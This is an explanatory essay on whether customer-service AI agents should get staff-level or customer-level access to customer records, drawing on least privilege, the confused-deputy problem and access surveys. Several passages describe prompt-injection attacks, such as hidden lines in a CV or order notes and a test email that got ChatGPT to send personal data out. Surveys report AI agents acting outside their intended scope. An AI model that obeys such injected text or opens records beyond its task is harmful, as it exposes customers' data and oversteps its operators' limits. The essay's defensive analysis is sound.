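# Should AI customer-service agents have the same data access as human staff?

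## What can support staff and AI agents see, and what makes someone an insider?

A customer-service AI agent is software built on a language model that talks to customers and can look up or change company data through tools, which are functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund". Companies put AI agents on the same chats and phone lines that human representatives answer, so they have to decide how much customer data the agents may access. They can give an agent staff-level access, which is the access a representative's role carries, usually to any customer's record, or customer-level access, which limits it to what the customer in the conversation may see and do. Customer-level access depends on having a verified customer, a person whose identity has been confirmed by the company's systems and not merely by the AI agent's opinion that they sound genuine.

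Suppose a retailer has 500,000 customer records, and its representatives can open any of them. Its AI agent handles 10,000 chats a day and normally needs one record per chat. Even if every chat came from a different customer, the agent would need only 2% of the records each day. With the same access as staff, it could also open the other 499,999 records during any chat.

### What a representative can open and change

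Retail software clearly separates what customers and staff can do. In WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, customers can edit their own account information and view their past and current orders. A shop manager can view, edit and delete orders, process refunds and look up other users' details, according to WooCommerce's *Roles and Capabilities*.

Contact-centre software works in much the same way. Companies use Amazon Connect, sold by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, to run phone and chat support. AWS's *Update Customer Profiles permissions for agents* (the "agents" here are people) lists what each permission adds. "View" lets a representative search for customer profiles and read details such as name and address, and "Edit" lets the representative change them. Search matters most here because it lets a representative open the record of somebody who never got in touch.

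Companies usually bundle such permissions into a role instead of granting them one by one. Shopify, another online-shop platform, describes a role in *Roles* as a staff member's job together with the permissions it requires. It supplies a ready-made "Customer support" role that merchants can adjust. Support roles vary in what they include. According to *What are user roles?* from Purple Dot, a pre-order service, its support staff can refund or cancel a pre-order and update the shopper's details, but they cannot export the pre-orders or open the finance pages. Shopify has separated refunds from other work on orders, so a merchant can let staff handle orders without letting them issue refunds.

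Most of these limits restrict what a representative can do, but few restrict which customers' records they can do it to. AWS's *List of security profile permissions in Connect Customer* includes a narrower role that shows representatives only the calls and chats they handled themselves. The imaginary retailer, like many real companies, does not limit access that narrowly.

The usual standard for a role's access is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *least privilege*, applies the rule to users and also to "processes acting on behalf of users", which covers AI agents. Both sides can appeal to this rule, because the minimum is 500,000 records if the AI agent's task is to answer the retailer's customers, but one record if its task is to answer the current customer. *Systems Security Foundations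 for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the way people use such software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An AI agent gets its task in ordinary language while it is running, so nobody knows the minimum until somebody has stated the task. The same is true of a representative answering the phone, and companies have mostly dealt with this by granting a broad role and trusting the person to open the right record.

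### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a customer of the retailer opens a chat and types "where is my refund?".

1. The message reaches the retailer's chat software. If the customer has signed in, the website has already confirmed who they are. If not, the software can demand a login or a one-time code before anything else happens.
2. The software passes the message to the language model, together with the retailer's written instructions and a list of the available tools.
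3. The model has no direct line to the database. It produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the inputs: "look up refund", say, and an order number. At this point the software can check whether the AI agent may use that tool at all, and whether the order belongs to the customer in the chat.
4. The tool queries the order database under some login, and the database checks whether that login may read that record.
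5. The result goes back to the model, which writes a reply or produces another tool call. The software can remove fields the customer should not see before the model reads them. For a change, such as a new delivery address, it can ask the customer to confirm first.

The last three steps can repeat several times in one chat, since one call may find the order and another the payment.

In Amazon Connect, an AI agent can run only the tools that its "security profile" permits, according to AWS's *How to use orchestrator AI agents*. A security profile is a group of permissions that matches a common job in a contact centre, and AWS's *Use agentic self-service* notes that AI agents and human staff use the same framework of profiles. A manager can therefore set up an AI agent's access much as they would a new employee's. But permission to run the refund look-up tool does not determine whose refunds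 the agent can look up. Either the database login or a check on the order number must set that limit.

The written instructions in step 2 are a much weaker safeguard than a correctly written database rule, which refuses the same request every time. The retailer can write "discuss only the customer's own orders", and the model will usually comply. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a permission check that relies on a probabilistic model might refuse correctly 99% of the time and still let an attacker exploit the remaining 1%. If 100 of the retailer's 10,000 daily chats were attempts to see another customer's record, a 1% failure rate would let through an average of one a day. An attacker who fails can also open a new chat and reword the request.

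So a great deal hangs on the login in step 4. Programs commonly sign in with a service account, a login that belongs to the program and has its own standing permissions. The alternative is for the program to act on behalf of somebody, which means running with the permissions of the person who made the request. That gives three basic arrangements for the retailer:

- The AI agent has its own staff-level account and can open any of the 500,000 records, whoever is chatting.
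- The AI agent works under a representative's login and can reach whatever that representative can reach.
- The AI agent has customer-level access and runs with the permissions of the verified customer in the chat.

All three have counterparts in commercial products. Agentforce, the AI agent product of the software company Salesforce, runs each agent under an assigned user identity. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) warns that this identity's permissions, not those of the person asking, limit what the agent can access.

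In Amazon Connect, an AI agent that assists a representative works inside that person's session. *In Amazon Connect Customer AI Agent's Agent Assistance* (2026) describes how an engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod encountered a tool that would not run, although the AI agent had permission to use it. The tool passed the permission check only once the representative had the same permission. The AI agent can therefore use only the tools that both of them may use.

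By default, AI agents from ServiceNow, which makes software for workplace requests, take on the identity of whoever invokes them. An agent therefore has the employee's access when an employee asks and the customer's access when a signed-in customer asks. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* reserves a separate "AI user", with its own roles, for agents that need more privileges than the person asking has.

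### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what can go wrong when a program has its own permissions. It describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in its own directory, SYSX, so the system's engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One day a user entered the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and because it did, the compiler overwrote the file and destroyed the billing information.

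The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could block all user output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could block the billing file by name, but then programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. He preferred to use a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who wanted output in a file would then have to give the compiler a permission they already had.

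A confused deputy, then, is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the idea an exact form. Write a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation *o* on a resource *r*. There is a confused deputy when four things are true of a user *U* and a deputy *D*:

1. *U* does not have the privilege (*o*, *r*).
2. *D* does have it.
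3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* carries out (*o*, *r*).

For the retailer, let *U* be a customer, *D* the AI agent, and (*o*, *r*) the act of reading another customer's order. An AI agent with its own staff-level account meets the second condition for every record in the database, and customers send it requests all day. The only condition left is the fourth, which depends on whether anyone can get the model to produce the wrong tool call. With customer-level access, the second condition fails because the AI agent, like the customer, cannot read the other order.

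An attacker can get the model to produce the wrong tool call through prompt injection, which is text that an AI agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. At the retailer, a similar line could sit in the notes on an order, which the AI agent reads while looking for a refund date. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could remove the design fault in Hardy's compiler, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. David C advises designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct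 use of the AI agent's tools. If the retailer's AI agent has staff-level access, that would let a stranger search the records of half a million people.

Human staff are confusable too, and call centres are an old target for social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving or persuading whoever controls it. A caller with a good story can talk a representative into opening the wrong account. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks on AI agents increasingly resemble social engineering. One example is a chatty, plausible work email containing instructions for an assistant to collect an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside address. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time. OpenAI is more hopeful than David C about the models themselves. It finds that safety training defeats most of the attacks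 it knows of, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. It still recommends designing systems to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

### Two meanings of "insider"

NIST's *security perimeter* defines a security perimeter as a boundary within which a particular security policy applies. In practice, it separates users and programs whose requests a system trusts from those whose every request it must check. The retailer's representatives are inside it, so they can open a record without proving to the order system that the customer is on the line. Customers are outside it, so the website checks each page they request against the account they signed in to. The AI agent is hard to place because the retailer runs it and is responsible for it, but much of the text that steers it comes from strangers.

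To "treat the AI agent as an insider" can mean giving it the records and tools a human representative would get, which widens its access. It can also mean monitoring it as a possible insider threat, the way a company watches for an employee who might steal data or whose login a thief might have taken over. That suspicion is a reason to narrow the AI agent's access.

Many security writers urge companies to treat AI agents as potential insider threats without endorsing staff-level access for them. Rasmussen (2026), in *AI agents are the new insider threat*, reports that Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, wants companies to treat AI agents as "thinking entities" that could become the ultimate insider threat. But Gautam also lists users giving an AI agent all of their own permissions among the most dangerous habits, and wants least privilege to apply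 to AI agents as it does to people. This is an argument against staff-level access, or at least against granting it by default.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* is easier to misread, because it recommends thinking of AI agents as "digital employees" with career paths. It prescribes that these employees have their own identity, the bare minimum of access, constant monitoring, regular reviews and prompt removal of their credentials when the work ends. It also notes that an outside chatbot can become an insider as soon as a token, a kind of digital key, gives it access to customer data. Being an insider is then a result of having access, so it cannot also be the reason for granting it. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, as does Okta, which published Rasmussen's article, so both benefit commercially if the threat looks large. But their advice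 on minimum access is ordinary least privilege, and it holds even if the threat is smaller than they suggest.

OpenAI comes closest to combining the two meanings. It recommends that companies ask what controls a human would have in a similar position and apply those to the AI agent. Its example is a representative who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds. The retailer could easily set the same refund limit for its representatives and its AI agent. Matching their access to records is harder, because the retailer's software doesn't limit which records a representative may open. Representatives stay out of the other 499,999 mostly because of their own judgement and the prospect of losing their jobs.

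## How much access do companies give AI agents today?

Security companies often report that businesses give AI agents as much access as they give employees, or more. Three surveys published in 2026 support part of that claim for AI systems in general, but none is about customer service. No published survey appears to compare the records that customer-service AI agents and human representatives can open.

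The three are Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026); a study by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, announced in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026); and a study by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security company Cequence.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor, and what it sells |
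|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders, by telephone, at organisations with 500 or more employees | December 2025 | Teleport: identity and access controls for computing infrastructure |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals, online, at organisations of various sizes | January 2026 | Aembit: access management for AI agents and other software |
| Cequence and EMA | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Published August 2026 | Cequence: protection for applications and AI agents |

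All three sponsors sell products that control what AI agents can do, so they gain if companies believe the problem is large. Aembit also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's questions. This doesn't make the figures false, but it's a reason to look closely at the wording of each question.

### Compared with a person in the same job

Only Teleport's interviewers asked for a direct comparison between the privileges a company grants its AI systems and those it would grant a person doing the same tasks. Of the respondents, 51% said the AI systems had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more, a total of 70%. Taken literally, this contradicts the idea that equal access is the norm, because at most 30% of these companies give AI the same access as people, and that 30% includes any that give AI less.

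Suppose the retailer's representatives cannot export the customer list or see the company's accounts. An AI agent that signs in with an administrator's database login could do both, so it would have more access than the representatives, even if nobody had decided that it should.

If the 205 respondents were a random sample, the 70% would be within about six points of the true figure, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the majority. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to customer service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes the respondents as US infrastructure security leaders. The most common uses of AI they reported were searching internal knowledge through chat (62%), building products with AI (56%), detecting incidents (50%) and automating compliance checks (46%). Some of that work may need wider access than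 a person would use. For instance, fault-monitoring software might have to read every server's logs, while an engineer opens only the few that look wrong. In customer service, by contrast, a chat about a late refund needs only that customer's record.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52% of respondents said that AI agents at least sometimes inherit access originally intended for humans or other systems. That category is broad enough to include a company where a single agent uses a billing program's old login, with no human permissions involved.

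A more useful figure is that 31% of organisations let AI agents operate under human user identities, which gives an agent the same access as the person. But 43% of organisations use shared service accounts and 52% use identities made for software. These figures total more than 100%, so many organisations evidently use more than one method. The 31% therefore counts organisations that do this with at least some agents, and the share of agents that work this way can't be worked out from it. The figure also doesn't distinguish assistants that help the employee whose login they use from agents that deal with the public.

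According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), only 18% of respondents base an AI agent's access on the agent's own permissions. More rely on preset rules, a shared account or the permissions of the person making the request. That last method, like ServiceNow's default, can give an agent staff-level or customer-level access, depending on who makes the request.

### Compared with what the task needs

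An AI agent with the same access as a person can still have far more than its task requires. The retailer's representatives, for example, have far more access than they need when they answer a question about one order. The other two surveys deal mainly with this kind of excess.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 74% of respondents said that AI agents often receive more access than necessary. In EMA's survey, 94% were confident that their AI agents did not have more access than they needed. Both organizations surveyed IT and security staff, and the surveys came out within about five months of each other, so a sudden change in practice is unlikely to explain the difference. Much of it is probably due to wording. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about AI agents in general, while EMA asked leaders about agents they were responsible for, and people tend to judge their own work more favorably.

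EMA then asked how the companies set up that access, and only 33% said they provision AI agents with least privilege. Since 94% were confident, at least 61% of the whole sample was confident without having taken that step. Some of these companies may be right, since a broad permission might suit a broad task, but they have little basis for being sure. Cequence describes the two-thirds of companies that don't use least privilege as running on broad standing permissions that are reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

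Standing permissions are a poor fit for customer service because the agent needs a different record in each chat. If a retailer approves its AI agent's database login in January, that approval still covers every record in June. Only 34% of the organisations in EMA's survey check an AI agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action.

Old pilots add to the excess access. EMA found that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their AI agent pilots, and Cequence reports that many of these had real access and credentials that nobody removed. If a retailer tries a refund chatbot and drops it, the chatbot's login to the customer database could still work.

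### Broad access and security incidents

Teleport's best-known result compares companies whose AI systems had more access than they needed ("over-privileged") with companies whose AI systems had access appropriate to the task ("least-privilege"). In the over-privileged group, 76% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, about 4.5 times the 17% rate in the least-privilege group.

Those incidents include many that nobody had confirmed. Across the whole sample, 35% of companies reported a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one, making 59%. Teleport gives no size for either access group, but the totals allow an estimate. If *p* is the over-privileged share of the sample, then

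76*p* + 17(1 − *p*) = 59,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.71. The least-privilege group would then contain about 59 companies, and its 17% would represent only ten with an incident.

The estimated share of 71% is almost identical to the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a person would get, so Teleport may have sorted the companies by their answers to that question. If so, the companies in the group with few incidents give AI the same access as a person or less, and the result is evidence against giving AI more access than a person, but not against giving it the same access. But Teleport describes the groups in terms of what access the task needs, which suggests it sorted them differently. The figures don't show which reading is right, so they are weak evidence on whether a company should choose staff-level or customer-level access.

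The link between broad access and incidents may also not be causal. Companies that use AI heavily probably grant it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. Teleport similarly attributes the 84% incident rate in financial services to firms there being further along in adopting AI. It also found an incident rate of 72% among companies confident in their AI deployment, against 33% for the rest, but becoming less confident would presumably not make a company safer. Causation could also run the other way, because a company that has just had an incident has good reason to conclude that its AI had too much access.

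In *2026 Research*, a summary on Teleport's own blog, Pitts (2026) first describes least privilege as "correlated" with fewer incidents, then writes in a later heading that applying it "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". The survey supports only the first claim. The confused deputy problem is a good reason to expect narrow access to limit damage, but the retailer shouldn't expect its own incidents to fall by a factor of 4.5.

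*Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports EMA's finding that 65% of organisations had seen an AI agent act outside its intended scope. That figure combines the 29% where the incident caused measurable harm, such as data exposure, financial loss or disruption, and the 36% that caught a near-miss before it caused harm. More than half of the organisations in the 65% had therefore avoided any damage. An AI agent can also exceed its intended scope in ways that don't involve customer records.

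Companies may not be able to count such events reliably. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's actions from a human's. If an AI agent and a human representative share a login, the record of who opened a customer's file shows the same name for both.

### What surveys of customer service ask

In Salesforce's *State of Service*, the survey closest to the retailer's situation, 66% of customer-service professionals said their organisations used AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier. The survey covered 3,075 people in 13 countries, who answered between March 9 and April 4, 2026, without knowing that Salesforce had commissioned it. About 41% were service leaders, 39% were representatives and the rest worked in service operations.

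Salesforce reports that most customer-service AI agents have access to at least some sensitive data, such as payment information, health records or personal identifiers, but only a minority have full access. These findings suggest more caution about access than the security companies' surveys do. Salesforce's commercial interest is the opposite of theirs, because it sells AI agents and benefits if buyers feel comfortable with them.

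The answer doesn't show whose data an AI agent can reach. Access depends at least on which fields the agent can read and which customers' records it can read them from. An agent that sees only the current customer's home address has access to some sensitive data, but so does one that can look up the address of every customer the company has ever had. "Full access" doesn't show that an agent has the same access as staff either, because a representative's own role may hide card numbers or medical details. A useful survey would ask whether the AI agent's login can open records other than the current customer's, and whether a representative's login can.

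Companies seem to worry about data privacy and security. In Salesforce's survey, 70% said that data privacy concerns delay or limit their use of AI. Deloitte Digital's *The future of service is the story of now* (2026), which surveyed contact-centre leaders between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 53% named data security and compliance as a top challenge. More named technology integration (72%) and old systems (58%). Those two problems could lead companies to give AI agents too much access, because a company that struggles to connect an agent to an old order system may use whichever login works.

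### How products put AI agents and staff on one system

According to their documentation, the main products often manage AI agents and employees through the same permission system. A company that already has a "Support staff" role can therefore give it to an AI agent without designing anything new. The documentation doesn't show how many companies choose staff-level access.

Amazon Connect's shared security profiles are one example. AWS's technical reference *CreateSecurityProfile* describes a profile that can hold up to 500 ordinary permissions and also list "flow modules", packaged workflows that an AI agent may run as tools. AWS's *associate_security_profiles* describes the command that attaches a profile to an AI agent. The command's format lists "USER" and "AI_AGENT" as possible recipients, but the command currently supports only "AI_AGENT".

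The retailer could give its AI agent the same profile as its representatives, or it could create a profile for refund chats that permits only one look-up tool. AWS's instructions are to create a separate profile that grants the tools the AI agent needs. AWS's *Create smarter contact center experiences with the Amazon Connect assistant* adds that companies can manage permissions field by field and filter a tool's output to return only relevant data. The retailer could therefore let its AI agent see a refund date but not the customer's payment details, even if representatives can see both.

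In *The AI Stewardship Imperative*, a marketing page for banks and other financial firms, Salesforce promises that its AI agents inherit "the exact same role-based access controls" as human employees, and that an agent can't see data that the user can't see.

When an employee uses an AI agent inside Salesforce, the agent runs with that employee's access, as Salesforce (2025) explains in its implementation guide for customer-facing agents. But when a customer opens a chat on a website, no employee is logged in, so the service agent runs as an "agent user", an account with its own profile and role. The same kinds of rules apply to this account as to an employee's, but the company decides what the account may see.

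The guide shows how much those two things can differ. It follows a fictional firm, Makana Medical Devices, as it builds an AI agent to answer common questions and manage support cases. Salesforce creates the agent user with minimal access. The guide then assigns it the role of CEO, the highest in the firm's hierarchy, which gives it access to all records that have sharing settings defined. The guide also lets the agent view every contact and view and edit every case. To simplify building and testing, it replaces the tools that work only for verified customers. A note advises readers to follow the principle of least privilege when they build their own agents.

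This is a tutorial, not a record of what any company runs, but it illustrates how an AI agent could end up with more access than a representative without anyone arguing that it should. A broad role makes every tool work on the first try, while a narrow one produces errors until someone identifies the missing permission. Once the agent works, customers won't notice that its role is too broad, so little prompts anyone to narrow it.

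Salesforce's other advice is much stricter. Its *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* tells administrators to grant the minimum permissions an agent needs and to review them regularly. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, which covers AI agents that connect to Salesforce from outside, argues most directly against copying a representative's role. It warns that an agent with a permission set built for a customer-service representative would also inherit access to sales opportunities, billing data, financial records and internal notes. Salesforce recommends listing the agent's actions first and building its permissions from that list. In its example, the agent can read only accounts, contacts and the parts of a case it needs for the customer's history.

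A company can use one permission system for staff and AI agents without giving them the same permissions. The retailer's accountants and warehouse workers may already use the same system but see different records, and its AI agent can also have its own role. If the retailer chooses to give the agent the representatives' role instead, it needs a better reason than that the software makes this easy.

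## Why give an AI agent the same access as staff?

The simplest argument for staff-level access is that an AI agent does the same job as a human representative. Customers contact both about problems such as late parcels and missing refunds, which neither can resolve without looking at the order. Supporters can add that cases move between AI agents and staff, that a company's existing oversight could cover the agent too, and that human staff have sometimes protected customer data very badly.

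### What an agent can do without the account

An AI agent that has only help pages and the conversation can tell a customer that refunds take five working days, but not where their own refund is. Kustomer's *Your AI Agent Can't Resolve What It Can't Reach* argues that such an agent can describe a process but can't complete it. Kustomer sells customer-service software, so it has an interest in the argument, but the basic point is hard to dispute.

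It is harder to say how much difference account access makes. The usual measure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that an AI agent resolves without a person. *The 7 Most Common AI Customer Service Mistakes*, published by My AskAI, which sells AI agents, gives the clearest before-and-after figure. One of My AskAI's customers, the European eyewear retailer Edel Optics, had an agent that resolved 20–30% of conversations when it had only help pages, and around 79% once Edel connected live order, delivery and tracking data. If the imaginary retailer had the same increase, its agent would resolve about 5,000 more of its 10,000 daily chats.

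My AskAI sums up the change as the same model with better inputs. But *How Edel Optics achieves 79% AI resolution, saving 150 hrs each month* describes a start-up period when Edel also added questions and answers from a spreadsheet and the agent wrote its replies as internal notes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from finishing the trial. My AskAI also produced the figures itself, without a comparison group. In *How to Automate Customer Service*, the company estimates that an agent with only written knowledge can resolve about a third of requests, which fits the Edel figures but comes from the same seller.

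Pupil Progress, a customer of Intercom, which also sells AI agents, got a large improvement in a different way. It rewrote its help pages for both human readers and Fin, Intercom's AI agent. Intercom's *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* reports that the resolution rate rose by about 20 points in two months, and that the team worked on content and data before giving Fin any actions to perform. Fin had some information about who was asking, since its answers could change with the user's role, but Pupil Progress still came close to Edel's result mostly by writing better pages. This is probably because the two companies get different questions, since a help page can explain how to use a product but can't locate a parcel.

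Intercom reports a 67% resolution rate across more than 7,000 customer teams, but it doesn't separate teams that connected account data from those that didn't, so the average doesn't show whether that data improves resolution. Vendors also differ in what they count. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy* reports that "deflection", where the customer never reaches a person, can exceed true resolution by 20 to 30 percentage points.

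Studies from companies that run their own agents are more careful, but none isolates the effect of account access. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in live use that combines help pages with business rules and details it has permission to read. Reviewers judged 89.52% of its sessions accurate, against 79.00% for an older system that used only help text. They measured accuracy, not whether the customer's problem was resolved, and several parts of the system had changed at once.

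*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests at the bank Nubank, which show different versions of an AI agent to different users. Compared with earlier versions, a new agent for card-delivery problems raised the share of cases settled without staff by 29 percentage points and a customer-satisfaction score by 37 points. Its satisfaction score was still ten points below that of expert staff. The results show that an agent connected to customer accounts can be useful in a bank, but not how much the connection contributes, because the agent wasn't compared with one that lacked account access.

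For questions about orders, access to the right data may matter more than a more capable model. *MindFlow* (2025) compared an AI agent that had order and delivery tools with an older rule-based system at an online household goods shop. Both scored about 65% on the study's main measure for order questions, because such questions usually have fixed, well-specified answers.

All of this supports giving an AI agent access to the current customer's account, but not to everyone else's. Edel's agent needed the order of the person writing to it, and so does the retailer's agent. No published test appears to compare an agent with customer-level access against one with staff-level access. Any difference would show up in requests that a customer's own permissions can't settle, such as a refund that only staff may approve.

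### Passing a case back and forth

Many cases start with an AI agent and end with a human representative. Gupta and colleagues treat a handoff with the full context as a basic requirement, because customers judge the whole experience, not just the automated part. Pasquale DeMaio, the vice president in charge of Amazon Connect, told the trade publication CX Dive that the AI agent tells the representative what has already happened and then keeps helping, for instance by suggesting answers.

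Unequal access could disrupt service when a case passes between an AI agent and staff. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI agent on Monday that a parcel is missing. A representative takes over, opens a claim with the courier and records it. On Thursday the customer reaches the AI agent again. If the agent can't read the claim, it will ask for the same details and perhaps open a second claim. With the representative's access, it would find the first one immediately.

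But on Thursday the agent needs only one case. The retailer can attach the case to the customer's account, so that the agent can read it only in that customer's chats. The handoff from agent to representative is even easier, because the representative's role already gives access to the record. DeMaio also gives a lack of permission as one reason for an AI agent to hand over a call, so Amazon Connect's handoffs are evidently meant to work when the agent has less access than staff.

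Internal notes are a harder problem because representatives write them for colleagues. A note might mention a suspicion of fraud or the phone number of the neighbour who took in the parcel. Strict customer-level access would hide the note, and the agent would lose some context. If the agent can read it, the retailer has to rely on the model to keep the sensitive parts out of its replies. Staff could write separate notes for the customer and for colleagues, but that adds work to every case. Continuity is therefore a fair reason to let an agent see slightly more about the current customer than the customer can, but not to let it open other customers' records.

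### Reusing roles, logs and reviews

A company with human representatives has already decided what they may do, how to record it and who checks it. It can apply much of this to an AI agent. Nubank turned the written procedures for its staff into step-by-step "routines" for its agents. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the agent greets the customer, retrieves the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a replacement if the card is still missing. Nubank also logs the inputs and outputs of every tool call. In Amazon Connect, supervisors can evaluate an AI agent's conversations for accuracy and compliance as they would an employee's. Reusing the existing system is cheaper than building a second one, and people have had years to find its mistakes.

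A company can apply its existing procedures, logs and reviews to an AI agent without giving the agent the same access role as staff. Gupta and colleagues note that customer-support agents typically need a small set of tools, often 5 to 15. The researchers design each tool to return only the fields the model needs. Nubank's agents thus follow staff procedures using functions made for the task.

A shared role also means that every later change to the representatives' access applies to the AI agent. If the retailer later lets representatives see full payment histories to handle fraud complaints, the AI agent can see them from the same day, even if it never handles such complaints.

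Reviews are less protective than they sound, too. Suppose a supervisor reads a random 1% of the retailer's chats, or 100 a day, and an attacker extracts another customer's address in five chats. The chance that the supervisor reads at least one of the five is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Automated log checks would do much better, since a program can examine every tool call for an order that doesn't belong to the customer in the chat. But the same program could check each call before it runs and refuse any that request another customer's order.

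### Other software already reads everything

The retailer's other programs often have more access than its representatives. Its billing program may read every order each night. Its website may use a single database login that can read every customer's record, while the site's code picks out the record of whoever signed in. Few people find this alarming. An AI agent is another program the retailer runs, so holding it to a stricter standard can seem arbitrary.

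Unlike an AI agent, the billing program doesn't take instructions from the text it processes. If a customer types "send me everyone's addresses" into the delivery notes, the program stores those words or prints them on a label. Its code determines which records it reads, and the customer can't change the code by filling in a form. Programmers have sometimes made mistakes that let a customer's text become part of a database command, an attack called SQL injection, but they can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, as David C argues. A customer's words can therefore steer what an AI agent looks up, and that flexibility is the reason for using one.

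The comparison therefore holds for an AI agent's tools, which are ordinary programs, but not for the model that chooses between them. The system Wu and colleagues describe separates the two. A language model first identifies what the customer wants and what kind of information would help. Ordinary code then fetches the permitted details and applies the company's rules to them. Finally, a language model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand over to a person, while code enforces the limits on what evidence the model receives and when a person must take over.

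The retailer's tools could likewise keep a login with access to the whole database, as long as their code determines whose record to fetch. The danger is in letting what a customer says influence that choice.

### Bribed and deceived staff

Human representatives also leak data, sometimes on a large scale. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer information. In a filing to the US financial regulator, Coinbase (2025) said the workers took it from systems "to which they had access in order to perform their job responsibilities".

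State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected by the Coinbase breach and gives the cause as "insider wrongdoing". The stolen data included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances, transaction histories, the last four digits of Social Security numbers and partly hidden bank account numbers. The workers could not reach customers' money, passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency. But Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* explains that attackers want such details so they can sound credible when they try to persuade victims to move their funds. Coinbase put its likely costs at $180 million to $400 million.

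Monitoring helped only partly. Coinbase told investors that it had caught and dismissed individual workers in the months before it received an extortion email on May 11, 2025. It concluded that they were part of a single campaign only after the email arrived. According to the Maine notice, the breach dates from December 26, 2024, four and a half months earlier.

A lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplied support staff to Coinbase, gives a more detailed account, which TaskUs rejects. The plaintiffs allege that one worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers, that the buyers paid $200 a picture, and that the worker sometimes took 200 pictures in a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). TaskUs said it had found only two employees who stole data. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025)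 cites a source who put the pay of TaskUs workers in India at $500 to $700 a month. If the alleged price and this pay range are right, four pictures would have earned a worker there more than a month's wages.

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued the IT company Cognizant over help desk staff who allegedly gave a hacker access. The help desk served Clorox's own employees rather than its customers, but the job of checking a caller's identity is similar. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial call transcripts in the complaint, in which a hacker asks for password resets and the staff allegedly comply without even asking for an employee number. Clorox blames these calls for a cyberattack in August 2023 that it says cost $380 million.

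Clorox alleges that it gave Cognizant straightforward procedures for checking callers, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. Cognizant answers that it provided a narrow help-desk service, performed it reasonably and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The case is unresolved. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026).

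An AI agent would remove some of these dangers. It has no use for $200 and no private curiosity about what a neighbour or a celebrity has ordered. But Salesforce's claim that AI agents, unlike people, don't "fall for social engineering tactics" is plainly too strong, given the email that fooled ChatGPT in OpenAI's test. Tests of AI agents under deception and the Instagram account hijackings also cast doubt on it.

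A deceived agent could also do more damage than a bribed worker. A person taking 200 pictures a day would need 347 days to copy 69,461 records, while an AI agent returning one record a second would need about 19 hours. The retailer could cap the rate, but it would have to anticipate the need. Because the same model answers every chat, an attacker who finds wording that works can also keep using it, whereas a story that fools one human representative may not fool the next.

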